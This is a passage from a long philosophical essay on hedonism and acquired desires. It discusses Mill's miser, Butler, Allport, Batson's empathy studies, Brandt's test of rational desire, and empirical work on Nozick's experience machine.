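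Mill could reply that the miser's pleasure in having the coins, rather than the coins themselves, is part of his happiness. This fits Mill's claim that those who desire virtue for its own sake do so because the consciousness of it is a pleasure, or because the consciousness of lacking it is a pain. But suppose a thief empties the miser's chest, and the miser dies years later without finding out. If the coins themselves were part of his happiness, he lost some happiness without feeling any different, and hedonism is false. If only his pleasure in thinking about them was part of it, he lost none. That is consistent with hedonism, but it makes it hard to see what Mill meant by saying that the miser wants money "in and for itself".

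The best solution is to separate what the miser wants from what is good for him. He wants the coins, but what is good for him is the pleasure he takes in having them. This consistently combines genetic hedonism with value hedonism. But Mill argued for value hedonism on the grounds that people desire nothing except happiness, and he treated desire as evidence of desirability. If the miser really desires coins, then by that rule coins are desirable too. Mill can therefore keep value hedonism only if he gives up his proof of it.

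Mill tries to close this gap by claiming that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact. This would rescue the proof but leave it almost empty, because whatever people wanted for its own sake would count as pleasant to them. It would also ruin the argument for the hedonic residue, since nobody could remove the miser's desire for coins and leave his pleasure in the thought of them.

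### Butler's food and stone

Five years before Gay's essay appeared, the English clergyman Joseph Butler published an objection to tracing desires back to pleasure. In the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), he asks why people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone. He answers that they have an appetite for food and none for stones, and that the appetite must exist before food can satisfy it.

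The same seems true of many other pleasures. The woman is delighted to hear that her friend is recovering, while a stranger hearing the same news feels very little. She is delighted because she already cared about her friend, so this delight cannot be the source of her caring. Her pleasure in learning some useless truth likewise seems to depend on her having wanted to know it.

Butler then argued that happiness consists in satisfying particular desires of this kind. He concluded that if a person's concern for her own happiness crowded out every other desire, she could not be happy. This is a serious problem for anyone who recommends the hedonic residue. After the removal, the woman would want pleasure as much as ever but would have lost most of her ways of getting it, since good news about her friend would no longer please her. She might still enjoy a warm bath, if bodily pleasures do not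 depend on a prior desire.

That last possibility gives the hedonist his best answer. He can agree with Butler about most adult pleasures but deny that the earliest ones work the same way. A baby tasting sugar for the first time can hardly have wanted it, yet it seems to enjoy it. Hartley's account can start from there. The child enjoys the taste, comes to want sweets, notices that coins buy sweets, comes to want coins, and is then pleased to get one. Butler is right that the pleasure of getting the coin depends on a desire for coins, but that desire came from an earlier pleasure that did not depend on a desire. The woman's friendship could have the same structure if she enjoyed her friend's jokes before she cared about her, and only later took pleasure in her friend's good news.

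This answer shows that genetic hedonism is coherent, but not that it is true. For the answer to work, there must be pleasures that do not depend on any desire, and enough of them to account for everything people later want. Sweetness and warmth are good candidates. Milk is less clear, because hunger presumably makes it more enjoyable. The view from Harlow's window is a harder case still, since the infant monkeys may have enjoyed it only because they were curious. And if an experience is pleasant only because the person wants it while having it, no pleasures are independent of desire.

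### Motives that outlive their origins

Both Gay and Mill thought that a desire could continue after its original purpose had gone. The psychologist Gordon Allport made this a general principle of adult motivation, arguing against Freud and others who explained every adult interest as a disguised basic instinct. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them, as a tree becomes independent of its seed. He wrote that "whatever bond remains" between the earlier and later motives "is historical, not functional."

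Besides the miser, Allport describes a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker and no longer needs the sea, but he longs for it more than ever. Another example is a good workman who cannot bring himself to do a shoddy job, even when good work costs him money. Allport's most striking example is a young mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the law and what the neighbours will say, but through looking after him she comes to love him. Years later she stands by him, even though he is a criminal and a burden to her and the neighbours think she indulges him.

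An origin test would remove this mother's love because it grew out of her fear of the neighbours. If Allport is right, the test would rely on a fact about her past that no longer explains why she loves her son. He could be right even if step 1 were true.

Mill had conceded something close to this about the will. He accepted that a person of settled virtue may go on doing right without any thought of pleasure, even when it brings more pain than pleasure. He attributed this to habit, and added that people sometimes desire a thing only because they have got used to willing it.

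Not everything that people and animals learn is so durable. Allport himself pointed out that a dog trained to salivate at the sound of a bell will stop unless food follows at least some of the time. A simple learning rule, of the kind that researchers on dopamine use to model learned wants, describes this well. Suppose that an animal assigns a value *V* to pressing a lever. After each press, it moves *V* a tenth of the way towards the reward *R* that it actually received:

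new *V* = *V* + 0.1 × (*R* − *V*)

The tenth is the learning rate. Suppose *V* starts at 1 and the food stops, so that *R* is 0 from then on. Each press then leaves nine tenths of the previous value, so *V* is 0.81 after two presses and 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, after 20. By that point the animal has lost almost 90% of its interest in the lever. If the miser's love of money worked like this, and only spending counted as a reward, he would be nearly indifferent to his gold after counting it 20 times without buying anything, but real misers can go on counting theirs for decades.

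According to Allport, the miser's desire no longer depends on any reward. A hedonist will say that the reward never stopped, because the miser enjoys counting his money. Gay mentioned this pleasure, and Hartley thought looking at large sums strengthened the love of money. Garson's monk keeps his desire for sex in much the same way.

But the miser's pleasure in counting also needs explaining. Gold has no sweet taste, and Butler would say that the miser enjoys counting it because he wants it. Suppose, then, that his pleasure each time equals his desire, so that *R* equals *V*. The term in brackets is now 0, and *V* never changes. The desire produces the pleasure that maintains it, long after the spending that first gave rise to it has ceased to matter. On this simple model, pleasure keeps the desire going, as the hedonist claims, even though the desire has become independent of its origin,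 as Allport claims.

Allport's experimental evidence is weaker than his examples. He cites rats that learned a habit while hungry and often performed it later when full. In another experiment, a researcher irritated rats' ears with a chemical. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears far more than usual, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. Nobody established whether the habit was permanent, and a slowly fading habit would look much the same over a month. Allport also mentions people who develop a lifelong phobia after a single accident or battle. But someone who avoids what frightens her gets few chances to learn that it is harmless, so her fear might persist even if it followed the learning rule perfectly.

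His human examples are plausible, but they are only anecdotes. Nobody checked, for instance, whether the banker still enjoys the smell of salt water. Hedonists still use learning by association in their arguments. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) relies on conditioning to defend the view that only happiness is good for a person.

### Elaine and the easy escape

However the mother came to love her son, one can ask whether she now helps him for his sake or to spare herself distress. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career on this question. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he contrasts his own view with La Rochefoucauld's remark that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain. In *Evidence for Altruism* (1991), Batson and Shaw state his hypothesis that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is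 to benefit the other person.

This is hard to test because a person who helps usually feels better as well. Batson and his colleagues looked for a situation in which a person could relieve her own distress without helping. In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), they had 44 female students watch another young woman, introduced as Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks. Each student then had the chance to take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place.

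The experimenters led some students to believe that Elaine was a lot like them, which was meant to increase their empathy, and led others to believe that she was quite different. They also varied whether students who declined to help could stop watching or had to go on watching her suffer.

A student who would help only to end her own discomfort at seeing Elaine suffer should leave when leaving is easy, because that ends the discomfort painlessly. If she wants Elaine to stop suffering, leaving achieves nothing. Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* (2023) reports that a little over 60% of students with low empathy helped when escape was difficult and only 18% when it was easy, while 91% of students with high empathy helped even when escape was easy. Macmillan's *People Help When Either Empathy or the Cost of Not Helping Is High* likewise reports that people high in empathy helped regardless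 of the consequences of not helping.

The 44 students were divided evenly among four conditions, so 18% is two people out of eleven and 91% is ten out of eleven. The groups are small, but the difference is very large. The article also describes a second experiment that varied empathy and ease of escape in the same way.

However, a student who leaves may still be unable to stop thinking about Elaine, and may expect to feel guilty for the rest of the day. One reader of the forum post *not for the sake of selfishness alone* suggests that the conditions may have offered different numbers of options, and that people may feel guiltier about choosing the most selfish of three options than the more selfish of two. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the students with low empathy could leave just as easily, and most of them did. But guilt might still be worse for someone who feels close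 to Elaine. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that the high-empathy students helped in order to stop watching, but weaker evidence against psychological hedonism in general.

Batson's experiment does not count against genetic hedonism. It tested whether students, at the moment they offered to help Elaine, were helping her as a means to something else. Gay could have accepted all the results, because he thought that people really do have affections for others, and that they learn them because they depend on one another for their happiness. The ten students who took Elaine's place may have found since childhood that people like themselves were pleasant company, and come to care about such people for their own sake, or they may have cared about other people from the start. They would have volunteered for the shocks in either case.

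## Brandt's procedure for testing desires against the facts

Mill and Allport both thought that a desire can outlast what first caused it. The American philosopher Richard Brandt asked which desires would also persist after a person came to know the facts thoroughly. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he set out a procedure for answering this question, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. He hoped to use it to reform moral language. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, calls Brandt's main claim the substitution thesis, which holds that philosophers could replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire and lose nothing worth saying. Whether a desire is rational would then be a question for psychology.

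### How the procedure works

Brandt applied the procedure to intrinsic desires. Instrumental desires obviously respond to facts. A woman with a toothache will stop wanting an appointment with her dentist when she hears that he has retired. It is less obvious that facts could change her desire for money if she wants it for its own sake.

To test such a desire, the person repeatedly brings to mind the relevant information available to her, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. If the desire would not survive this procedure, it is irrational. Brandt counted every other desire as rational, including any new desire the procedure would produce.

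Any change in a desire must come from the information alone. Brandt excluded the prestige of another person, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. According to Sennett, he thought each of these could bring in somebody's values along with the facts. The name "cognitive psychotherapy" is misleading because Brandt took from real therapies only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic, and his procedure does not need a therapist.

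Brandt expected facts to weaken desires because he thought people learn many desires by conditioning, in which something neutral becomes attractive after it has accompanied something pleasant. Piper (2013), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, describes three ways of undoing this conditioning. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant takes the place of the pleasant thing. In inhibition, the neutral thing keeps appearing on its own until it no longer attracts the person. In discrimination, the most important of the three for Brandt, the person reminds herself how the thing she wants differs from similar things.

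Brandt described four kinds of mistaken desire, which Piper illustrates as follows:

- Some desires depend on false beliefs. A man wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be financially secure for life, and then discovers that they care more about whether he is happy.
- Some come from advertising or cultural bias and not from experience of the thing itself. Someone may dislike the idea of a low-prestige job that he would find quite satisfying.
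- Some come from generalizing from an untypical example, as when a person fears all dogs because one dog bit her.
- Some come from severe deprivation early in life. A child who grows up poor may become an adult who cannot stop accumulating wealth.

The stockbroker is an odd example, because he seems to want the job only as a means to pleasing his parents. The example would fit better if he had wanted the job for so long that he had forgotten why, like the people who stop at Gay's "resting places".

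### A craving for condensed milk

In another of Piper's examples, a baby gets condensed milk from the same person who comforts him, and comes to associate the milk with the comfort. As a man, he craves condensed milk and neglects his friends, although they could give him the emotional support he is missing.

He first checks that the craving is intrinsic by asking whether he would still want the milk if it did nothing else for him. Then he collects the relevant facts: the comfort came from a person, not the milk; he got it with milk only because of how his family happened to feed him; and his friends' affection would comfort him now. He pictures all this in detail, day after day, and presumably when he is reaching for a tin. Nobody tells him that the craving is childish, and he does not reward himself for resisting it. If the craving disappears, it was irrational.

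Reminding oneself of the facts may weaken a craving without removing it. Brandt wrote that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it", where a self-stimulation is one round of this reminding. Suppose a man's craving has a strength of 10, falls to 3 and then stays there however often he repeats the exercise. On Brandt's view, seven tenths of the original craving was irrational and the rest was not.

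Under an origin test, the man would have to drop the whole craving as soon as he knew how it began. For Brandt, a desire is irrational if it fades when the person thinks about the facts and rational if it does not, whether it was learned or inborn. A desire's history matters only because it suggests that the desire may fade and because it is one of the facts the person can think about. Brandt's list of mistaken desires can make his procedure look like an origin test because it sorts most of them by how they arose.

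The difference is clearest for desires that come from deprivation. Suppose the woman who wants more money than she will ever spend grew up poor. Piper doubts that thinking about early poverty would remove her desire. It might strengthen the desire by giving her a reason to congratulate herself on how far she has come, or the desire might be so much a part of her character that nothing could remove it. In either case, her love of money would be rational by Brandt's definition, whatever he expected to happen to it.

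### What Brandt thought would survive

Brandt knew his definition had consequences like this. He wrote that some desires may resist every attempt to extinguish them because people learned them so firmly at an early age. He accepted that these desires count as rational and remarked only that this might surprise the reader.

He also considered a stricter rule, under which a response is irrational if it could conceivably weaken when the person keeps reminding herself that the thing she likes is different from whatever first made it likeable. For example, a man who kept reminding himself that his mother is not the same thing as warmth or milk might conceivably love her a little less. Brandt rejected this rule because it would make virtually all learned likings irrational. In a passage Piper quotes, his examples are a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother, desire for the things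 one likes, and "desire even for one's own happiness".

The desire for happiness is awkward for anyone who hopes that a rule of this kind will leave only the desire for pleasure. Hartley thought the general desire for happiness was itself learned, and Brandt seems to have thought something similar, since he listed it among learned responses. If they are right, a rule strict enough to remove a man's affection for his mother could also remove his desire to be happy.

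Brandt's solution was to count a desire as irrational only if the procedure would actually weaken it. Piper objects that this is no distinction, because what "would" happen is as hypothetical as what could conceivably happen. That seems too harsh. A dry sugar lump would dissolve in water and a dry marble would not, although we can imagine either one dissolving. But Piper is right that if only actual weakening counts, we have to wait and see what happens to each desire before we call it rational, and Brandt wanted to reach some conclusions in advance.

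In particular, Brandt wanted to show that benevolence is rational. According to Piper, he argued that children respond to other people's feelings in their second year, which is too early for them to have learned to do so, and that a response that appears so early would resist extinction. It is doubtful that the response is unlearned, since a child that age has had many months to associate other people's smiles with pleasant things. But benevolence will pass Brandt's test even if it is learned, provided children learn it early and firmly enough.

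Piper also distinguishes sympathy, which Brandt described as disliking other people's distress and liking their pleasure, from benevolence, which is a desire for their happiness. Someone could feel terrible at the sight of Elaine receiving shocks and want only to leave the room, so a desire to help might fade even if sympathy never does.

Brandt conceded that his procedure might not produce benevolence in a selfish person. Piper thinks it could also destroy benevolence in someone who already has it. A person with an optimistic view of humanity might learn enough about other people to conclude that only a few people, herself included, are entitled to be happy. Benevolence would then be irrational for her, though it might still be rational for a neighbour who learned the same facts and still cared about others.

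Even so, Brandt expected much more than hedonic desires to survive his procedure. Although he relied heavily on conditioning to explain desires, he thought concern for others would survive, and he revised his rule so that it would not condemn affection for one's mother. If he is right, the woman can expect to go on caring about her friend.

### Happiness in 1979 and 1989

Happiness was already central to the 1979 book, but mainly as what a benevolent person wants for everybody. Brandt argued that a rational and perfectly benevolent person would support whichever moral system could be expected to produce the most happiness for all sentient creatures, after subtracting burdens such as restrictions on freedom and guilt. Piper calls this a tautology, because a person who wants to maximize happiness will of course choose the system that maximizes it.

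Ten years later, in "Fairness to Happiness", Brandt turned to what is good for an individual. According to Silverstein, he defined this as the object of a "fully and vividly informed" desire, and then argued that only happiness fits the definition. On this reading, happiness is good for a person only because she desires it, which supplies the link between desire and a person's good that the argument from the hedonic residue lacked.

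Silverstein's evidence for this reading is uneven. He quotes Brandt's definition and Brandt's description of part of the view as a "carefully restricted form of desire theory", but he states the crucial claim, that nothing except happiness qualifies, in his own words. He also refers readers to the 1979 book for a fuller presentation of the theory, and that book does not obviously lead to the same conclusion.

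The woman's desire to know useless truths may resist correction by the facts. Her curiosity may well be inborn, judging by Harlow's infant monkeys, or she may have learned it too early and too firmly for any fact to weaken it. Either way, the desire is rational under Brandt's 1979 rule. If what is good for her is whatever she would want with full and vivid information, then knowing those truths is good for her, whether or not it makes her happy. Likewise, if her concern for her friend survives that information, the friend's recovery is good for the woman even if she never hears about it.

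Brandt could have avoided these results in two ways. He could have decided that informed people would stop wanting anything but happiness, which would mean giving up much of what he said in 1979. Or he could have held that informed people would keep other desires, but that not all of these determine what is good for the person who has them. A benevolent desire, for example, is about what is good for somebody else. The phrase "carefully restricted" suggests he did the second. Silverstein would then be right that Brandt thought only happiness is good for a person, but it would not follow that Brandt thought people would desire nothing else. Curiosity would still be a problem, because the woman wants to know the truth herself, so Brandt would need a further restriction to exclude her desire.

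### The alcoholic who knows the facts

Brandt was content to call some stubborn desires rational, but Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. He describes an alcoholic who keeps drinking after his family and friends have abandoned him and he has lost his job, and a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger to himself. Knowing the facts does not weaken either man's desire, so both desires pass Brandt's test, although they look like typical examples of irrationality.

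One could reply that these men have not taken in the facts. Sennett answers that this is speculation at best, and at worst assumes what it is supposed to prove. If the only evidence that the alcoholic has not appreciated the facts is that he still wants to drink, no desire could count as a counterexample. Sennett also mentions people with severe psychosis, whose desires do not respond to such methods at all and would therefore all count as rational. Brandt could fairly say that he designed his procedure for people who function normally. But Sennett thinks many ordinary people have at least one desire that is just as unresponsive, and the alcoholic is a fairly ordinary case.

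Piper traces part of the trouble to Brandt's definition of "relevant", which counts information as relevant to a desire only if it affects that desire. Suppose a man wants to drink himself into oblivion, and reading about liver disease in a medical journal leaves this desire unchanged. The facts about his liver are then irrelevant by definition, so nobody can accuse him of ignoring relevant facts. Piper concludes that Brandt has told us which desires are psychologically healthy, not which are rational. Brandt may not have done even that, since the drinker's desire survives the test and is hardly healthy.

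Piper contrasts two readings of the procedure. On the first, a desire is rational because it survives, for whatever reason. On the second, it survives because the person, once she knows the facts, recognizes that it is rational. The second reading would not count the alcoholic's desire as rational, since it survives even though he sees nothing to be said for it. But Brandt chose the first because he wanted a test that did not depend on anyone's prior judgment about which things are worth wanting.

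Sennett suggests a different repair, dividing desires into three groups. Irrational desires are those that the facts would alter, rational desires are those that the facts would create or strengthen, and non-rational desires are those that the facts would leave unchanged. The alcoholic's craving would be non-rational, which is less surprising than calling it rational.

This repair does not help the hedonist. The woman's wish to be rid of her toothache will survive any amount of information about teeth, but the information does not create the wish and need not strengthen it, so the wish is also non-rational. If the only support for the aversion to suffering is that it survives the facts, the alcoholic's craving has the same support. A hedonist who thinks one of them deserves more respect needs a reason other than how persistent it is.

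### Desires that fade for bad reasons

Brandt's test can also eliminate desires that seem all right. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines wanting tripe for dinner, though the desire would not survive repeated and vivid thoughts about where tripe comes from. He does not see why this should affect his plans. He also imagines someone who wants to spend her life with a man but would stop wanting to if she knew every thought he had ever had. She will never know all those thoughts, so it is hard to see why they give her a reason to leave him.

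In these examples the facts affect the desire through squeamishness or insecurity, and a person might rather lose those traits than the desire. Hubin adds a more extreme case, in which vivid awareness of all the relevant facts might happen to put a person's brain into a state that leaves her unable to desire anything. That would tell us nothing about whether her original desires were rational. Hubin concludes that what matters is whether a desire should survive awareness of the facts, not whether it would.

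It is easy to say when an instrumental desire should fade. In Hubin's example, an investor wants shares in a company that is about to collapse. She should stop wanting them because they will not make her the money she is after. A basic desire, in Hubin's sense, does not depend on another desire in this way. He thinks people can examine its causes and effects but cannot give reasons for it, and this applies to the desire to avoid pain as much as to any other. So replacing "would" with "should" does not let the hedonist keep the desire for pleasure and discard the rest.

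### How to present the facts

Sennett questions whether the procedure relies on facts alone, as Brandt intended. Some of the therapies that confront patients with facts also relax or hypnotize them, possibly because people take in facts like these better when they are relaxed. Brandt left out relaxation but kept repetition, vividness and good timing, and Sennett sees no clear principle behind this choice. People do not usually need to repeat a fact, or wait for the right moment, before they are justified in believing it.

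He adds that drugs and conditioning change desires, just as facts do. If a drug removed the craving for condensed milk, nobody would conclude that the craving had been a chemical mistake. Similarly, when the craving fades after the man has thought about his childhood, it does not follow that the craving was a mistake about his childhood, because the thoughts may simply have removed it as a drug would.

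The result of the procedure may also depend on how the person represents the facts. Suppose that the woman's friend is recovering. The woman could think of this as a column of improving blood counts, or she could picture her friend walking up the garden path. Both representations are accurate, but the second seems much more likely to sustain her concern. Two equally vivid pictures may also have opposite effects. She may want money less after picturing a lonely old miser in a cold house, but more after picturing a family losing its home over unpaid rent.

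Brandt asked for an ideally vivid representation, but there may be no single ideal. If a desire is irrational only when it would fade under every accurate representation of the facts, very few desires are irrational, because almost any desire would survive some accurate representation. If fading under just one is enough, almost every desire is irrational. Anyone who appeals to idealized wishes, as coherent extrapolated volition does, faces the same choice. It also affects the prediction that only the desire for pleasure would survive, because a hedonist could make this come true by describing friendship in statistics and a hot bath in vivid detail.

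### Why anyone should want rational desires

Suppose the procedure shows that the man's craving for condensed milk would disappear. He can still ask why he should go through with it, or why he should ignore the craving in the meantime. Brandt devoted a chapter to this question, and Hubin reports two of his answers. The first is that people in fact prefer to have rational desires, because desires that conflict with what they know make them uncomfortable. The second is that irrational desires tend to leave people worse off, as the craving does when it takes the place of friendship.

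Both answers depend on something the person already wants. Brandt admitted this, writing that "if you are uninterested in happiness or avoiding dissonance, the 'argument' doesn't work". This makes his case for dropping a desire much weaker than step 2 of the three-step argument, which rules out every desire acquired through pleasure. The man with the craving has a good reason to lose it, since he would be happier with friends. But someone who enjoys tripe every Friday, and never thinks about where it comes from, would only lose a pleasure by going through Brandt's procedure.

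## The experience machine and the reply that refusing it is learned

If the woman lost all her acquired desires and wanted only pleasure and relief from suffering, she would have no reason to turn down a machine that gave her a lifetime of pleasant illusions. As she is, she would probably refuse it. For decades most philosophers thought such refusals showed that value hedonism is false. Some hedonists reply that people refuse only because they have learned to want the truth through the happiness it brought them, so the refusal is no evidence against hedonism.

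Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could give people any experience they wanted. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two years. While she is inside, she believes it is all really happening. Everyone else can connect too, so nobody outside needs her help.

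In Nozick's 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and the customer connects for the rest of her life. Connecting for life removes a reason for refusing that a hedonist could share. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 9% of the people who refused the earlier version in one survey said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing".

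Nozick thought people had three reasons to refuse. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has been in the tank for years is neither kind nor unkind. Nozick called such a person "an indeterminate blob". People also want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have made up. He then imagined further machines that would supply what the first one lacked. One turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, and another produces any result in the world that she would have produced herself. He thought people would still object to having machines live their lives for them.

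Nozick also gave an example without a machine. A man takes pride in his art and is happy with his wife and children. In fact the critics snicker behind his back, his wife is having affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few people would wish such a life on their own children, however pleasant it felt. Nozick observed that the man enjoys his success because he thinks it is real, and that he wants it to be real. Butler would have said that the man's pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure.

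### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

Silverstein agrees that refusing the machine shows people care about more than their experiences, but he denies that this refutes value hedonism. He thinks Nozick used "matters" in two senses. If it matters to someone whether it rains today, she has hopes that depend on the weather, but the weather need not be part of what makes her life good for her. Value hedonism is about what is good for people, so facts about what they want cannot refute it without a premise that connects the two.

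One such premise is that getting what one wants is what makes one's life go well. Nozick did not rely on it, since he held that contact with reality is important whether or not people want it, and that they want it because it is important. The premise also has a consequence Nozick's followers would not like. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a minority of people want to connect to the machine, and on this view they would be better off doing so.

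A more modest premise is that nearly everyone wanting something for its own sake is evidence that it is good. The best explanation for so many people caring about reality would then be that contact with reality is good in itself. Silverstein responds by imagining a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that nearly everyone wants to smoke for its own sake. These people don't enjoy smoking, and they refuse a cure because all they want is another cigarette. It is hard to believe that smoking is good for them.

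This example shows that even a nearly universal intrinsic desire can be misleading. It does not show that such desires are never evidence, nor does Silverstein claim this. The smokers' desire is easy to discount because we know a chemical produced it. A hedonist who wants to discount people's refusal of the machine needs a comparable explanation for it.

### Leaving the machine

People may refuse because they misunderstand the offer. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's 1974 version to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and 66 of them (84%) refused. When he asked why, about 34% of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying about a breakdown or about people who depended on them. Another 10% seemed to have added something to it, such as the idea that the machine was scary or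 unnatural. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unfair to count this second group as mistaken, since one of Nozick's own objections was that the machine is artificial. Excluding both groups still leaves about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances.

Another explanation is that people prefer whatever they already have. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking people whether they would leave an experience machine if they were already in one. Felipe De Brigard tried this in 2010 with students who, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, had no previous exposure to philosophy. In the part of his story quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), an official tells the student that their whole life has been a simulation and that the company connected the wrong person. The student can go back to real life, or stay connected and have the memory of this conversation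 removed.

De Brigard used several versions of the story, with 24 students for each:

- In one version, the student is really a prisoner in a maximum-security prison. Only 3 of the 24 chose reality.
- In another, the student is really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco. Half chose reality and half chose to stay.
- A third version gave no description of the student's real life. Reality proved about as attractive as it did with the offer of Monaco.
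- A fourth added that life outside was not at all like the life the student had experienced so far. In this version 59% chose to stay.

Summaries often quote only the prison result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, reports that the proportion choosing reality dropped to 13%. That result is weak evidence about whether reality is good in itself, because anyone who valued reality might still prefer a pleasant illusion to prison, and Nozick had excluded comparisons with very bad alternatives. The other versions are more informative. If most people valued contact with reality as highly as Nozick thought, many more than half should have left the machine for a life of wealth in Monaco. But the Monaco result is also hard to explain if people want only pleasure, since a multimillionaire's life sounds more pleasant than a student's.

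Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, attributes both Nozick's refusals and De Brigard's results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In one experiment he cites, researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar and offered to swap it for the other. Only about 10% accepted. Psychologists have found that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain.

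Suppose a woman values her present life at 10 and life in the machine at 15, and counts losses double. If she is offered the machine, she compares a gain of 15 with a loss that feels like 20, and refuses. If she is already in the machine and is offered reality, she compares a gain of 10 with a loss that feels like 30, and refuses again. Her refusal to connect therefore does not show that she thinks real life is better. But she would accept a machine she valued at more than 20. Since Nozick offered a lifetime of bliss, counting losses double would explain her refusal only if she valued that bliss at less than twice her ordinary life.

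Basil Smith offered a different explanation in 2011, arguing that anyone who leaves or enters the machine may lose familiar people and places, and that it is not irrational to want to keep them. When Smith ran a reversed version that put extra emphasis on having to start a new life in reality, 71% chose to stay in the machine. His participants came from two countries and were more varied than De Brigard's students. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, accepts that Smith's explanation fits De Brigard's results and his own, and that it is unclear whether bias or a reasonable attachment accounts for them.

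In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) reports two relevant surveys. He asked 140 Americans to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine where life would be vastly more enjoyable and free of illness, and where they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people. Asked what would be best for themselves, leaving aside the effect on others, 42% said they should accept. He then asked another 101 people to imagine that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact again. Of this group, 68% said they should accept.

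Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, since the proportion refusing the machine fell from 58% to 32%. But those percentages count people and don't measure how much anyone values reality. The result does suggest that many people refuse the machine because they want to keep their friends, and care less about reality in general. This helps hedonists only a little, because the difference between the two groups also suggests that some people would accept simulated friends only if they had already lost the real ones. The simulated friends would be more enjoyable in either case, so these people seem to want the friends themselves.

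### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers also tried to remove the status quo from the choice. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has just found out that he has been moving between reality and an experience machine without knowing it. He has spent half of his life in each, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences were in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and will not remember choosing. Weijers asked about 80 students what would be best for Boris, regardless of anyone else, and 55% chose the machine, which in a group of that size is not significantly different from an even split.

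Only 16% had accepted Nozick's machine for themselves, so this is a large change. In his 2018 talk, Weijers attributes 16 percentage points of it to making the story clearer and removing distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to the fact that Boris has already spent half his life in the machine. The last change is the most direct test of status quo bias, and it accounts for less than a third of the total. In an earlier run of the experiment, 60% of 124 students favoured the machine for a Boris with this divided past, compared with 48% of 93 for a Boris who had always lived in reality. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias, as Weijers intended, but people may care less about whether a stranger's life is real than about whether their own is.

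Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone can choose the machine for Boris without being a hedonist. They might think that contact with reality and pleasure are both good for Boris, but that pleasure counts for more. The machine could then be the better choice because it offers much more pleasure. Rowland thinks De Brigard's results support the view that many people think this way, because far more students chose Monaco than prison. But a pure hedonist would also prefer Monaco to prison, so that difference shows only that people care about pleasure.

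Other changes to the story also have large effects. Hindriks and Douven found in 2018 that 29% of people would accept a short version of Nozick's machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similar pleasure. A pill sounds more familiar than a tank. It also leaves people's perception of the world intact, so a person who takes it still has real friends, even if she feels happier about them than the facts justify. Value hedonism implies that both offers are worth accepting. If people worry about losing contact with reality, more of them should accept the pill than the machine. More did, although nearly half still refused it.

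In 2021 Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a machine with no simulated world, which would keep every sentient being in a constant state like a heroin high. Only 5.3% called this a good future that we should desire to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some may have imagined the state as boring or disgusting, contrary to the story. Asking about a future for every sentient being also invites a moral judgment, whereas value hedonism is about what is good for each person. The answers are therefore not directly comparable to those about Boris.

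Philosophers do not seem much better than other people at thinking about the experience machine. Löhr tested both groups in 2018 and found that philosophers' answers to different versions of the thought experiment were only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had ignored or added to the scenario. One philosopher wrote of being unable to ignore "my husband and son", although the question was about the philosopher's own good.

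Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists have used such results to deny that there is any widespread intuition against their view. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and aversion to risk may explain why people refuse the machine. He also cites people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But unlike Nozick's deceived customers, these people know they are using a computer, and the friends they make there are usually real people.

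### Two lives that feel the same

Some philosophers compare two lives that feel the same from the inside, instead of asking whether anyone would connect to the machine. In Roger Crisp's 2006 example, one person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries and loves other people, while another has exactly the same experiences in an experience machine. Crisp, a hedonist, holds that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, but most people apparently think the first is better. Shelly Kagan gave a similar example in 1994, of a businessman whose family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him. Eden Lin argued in 2016 that such comparisons are the right way to use the machine, because the two lives differ only in their connection to reality.

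Rowland tested a comparison like this by changing Boris's story so that he would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant, though the story did not say so.

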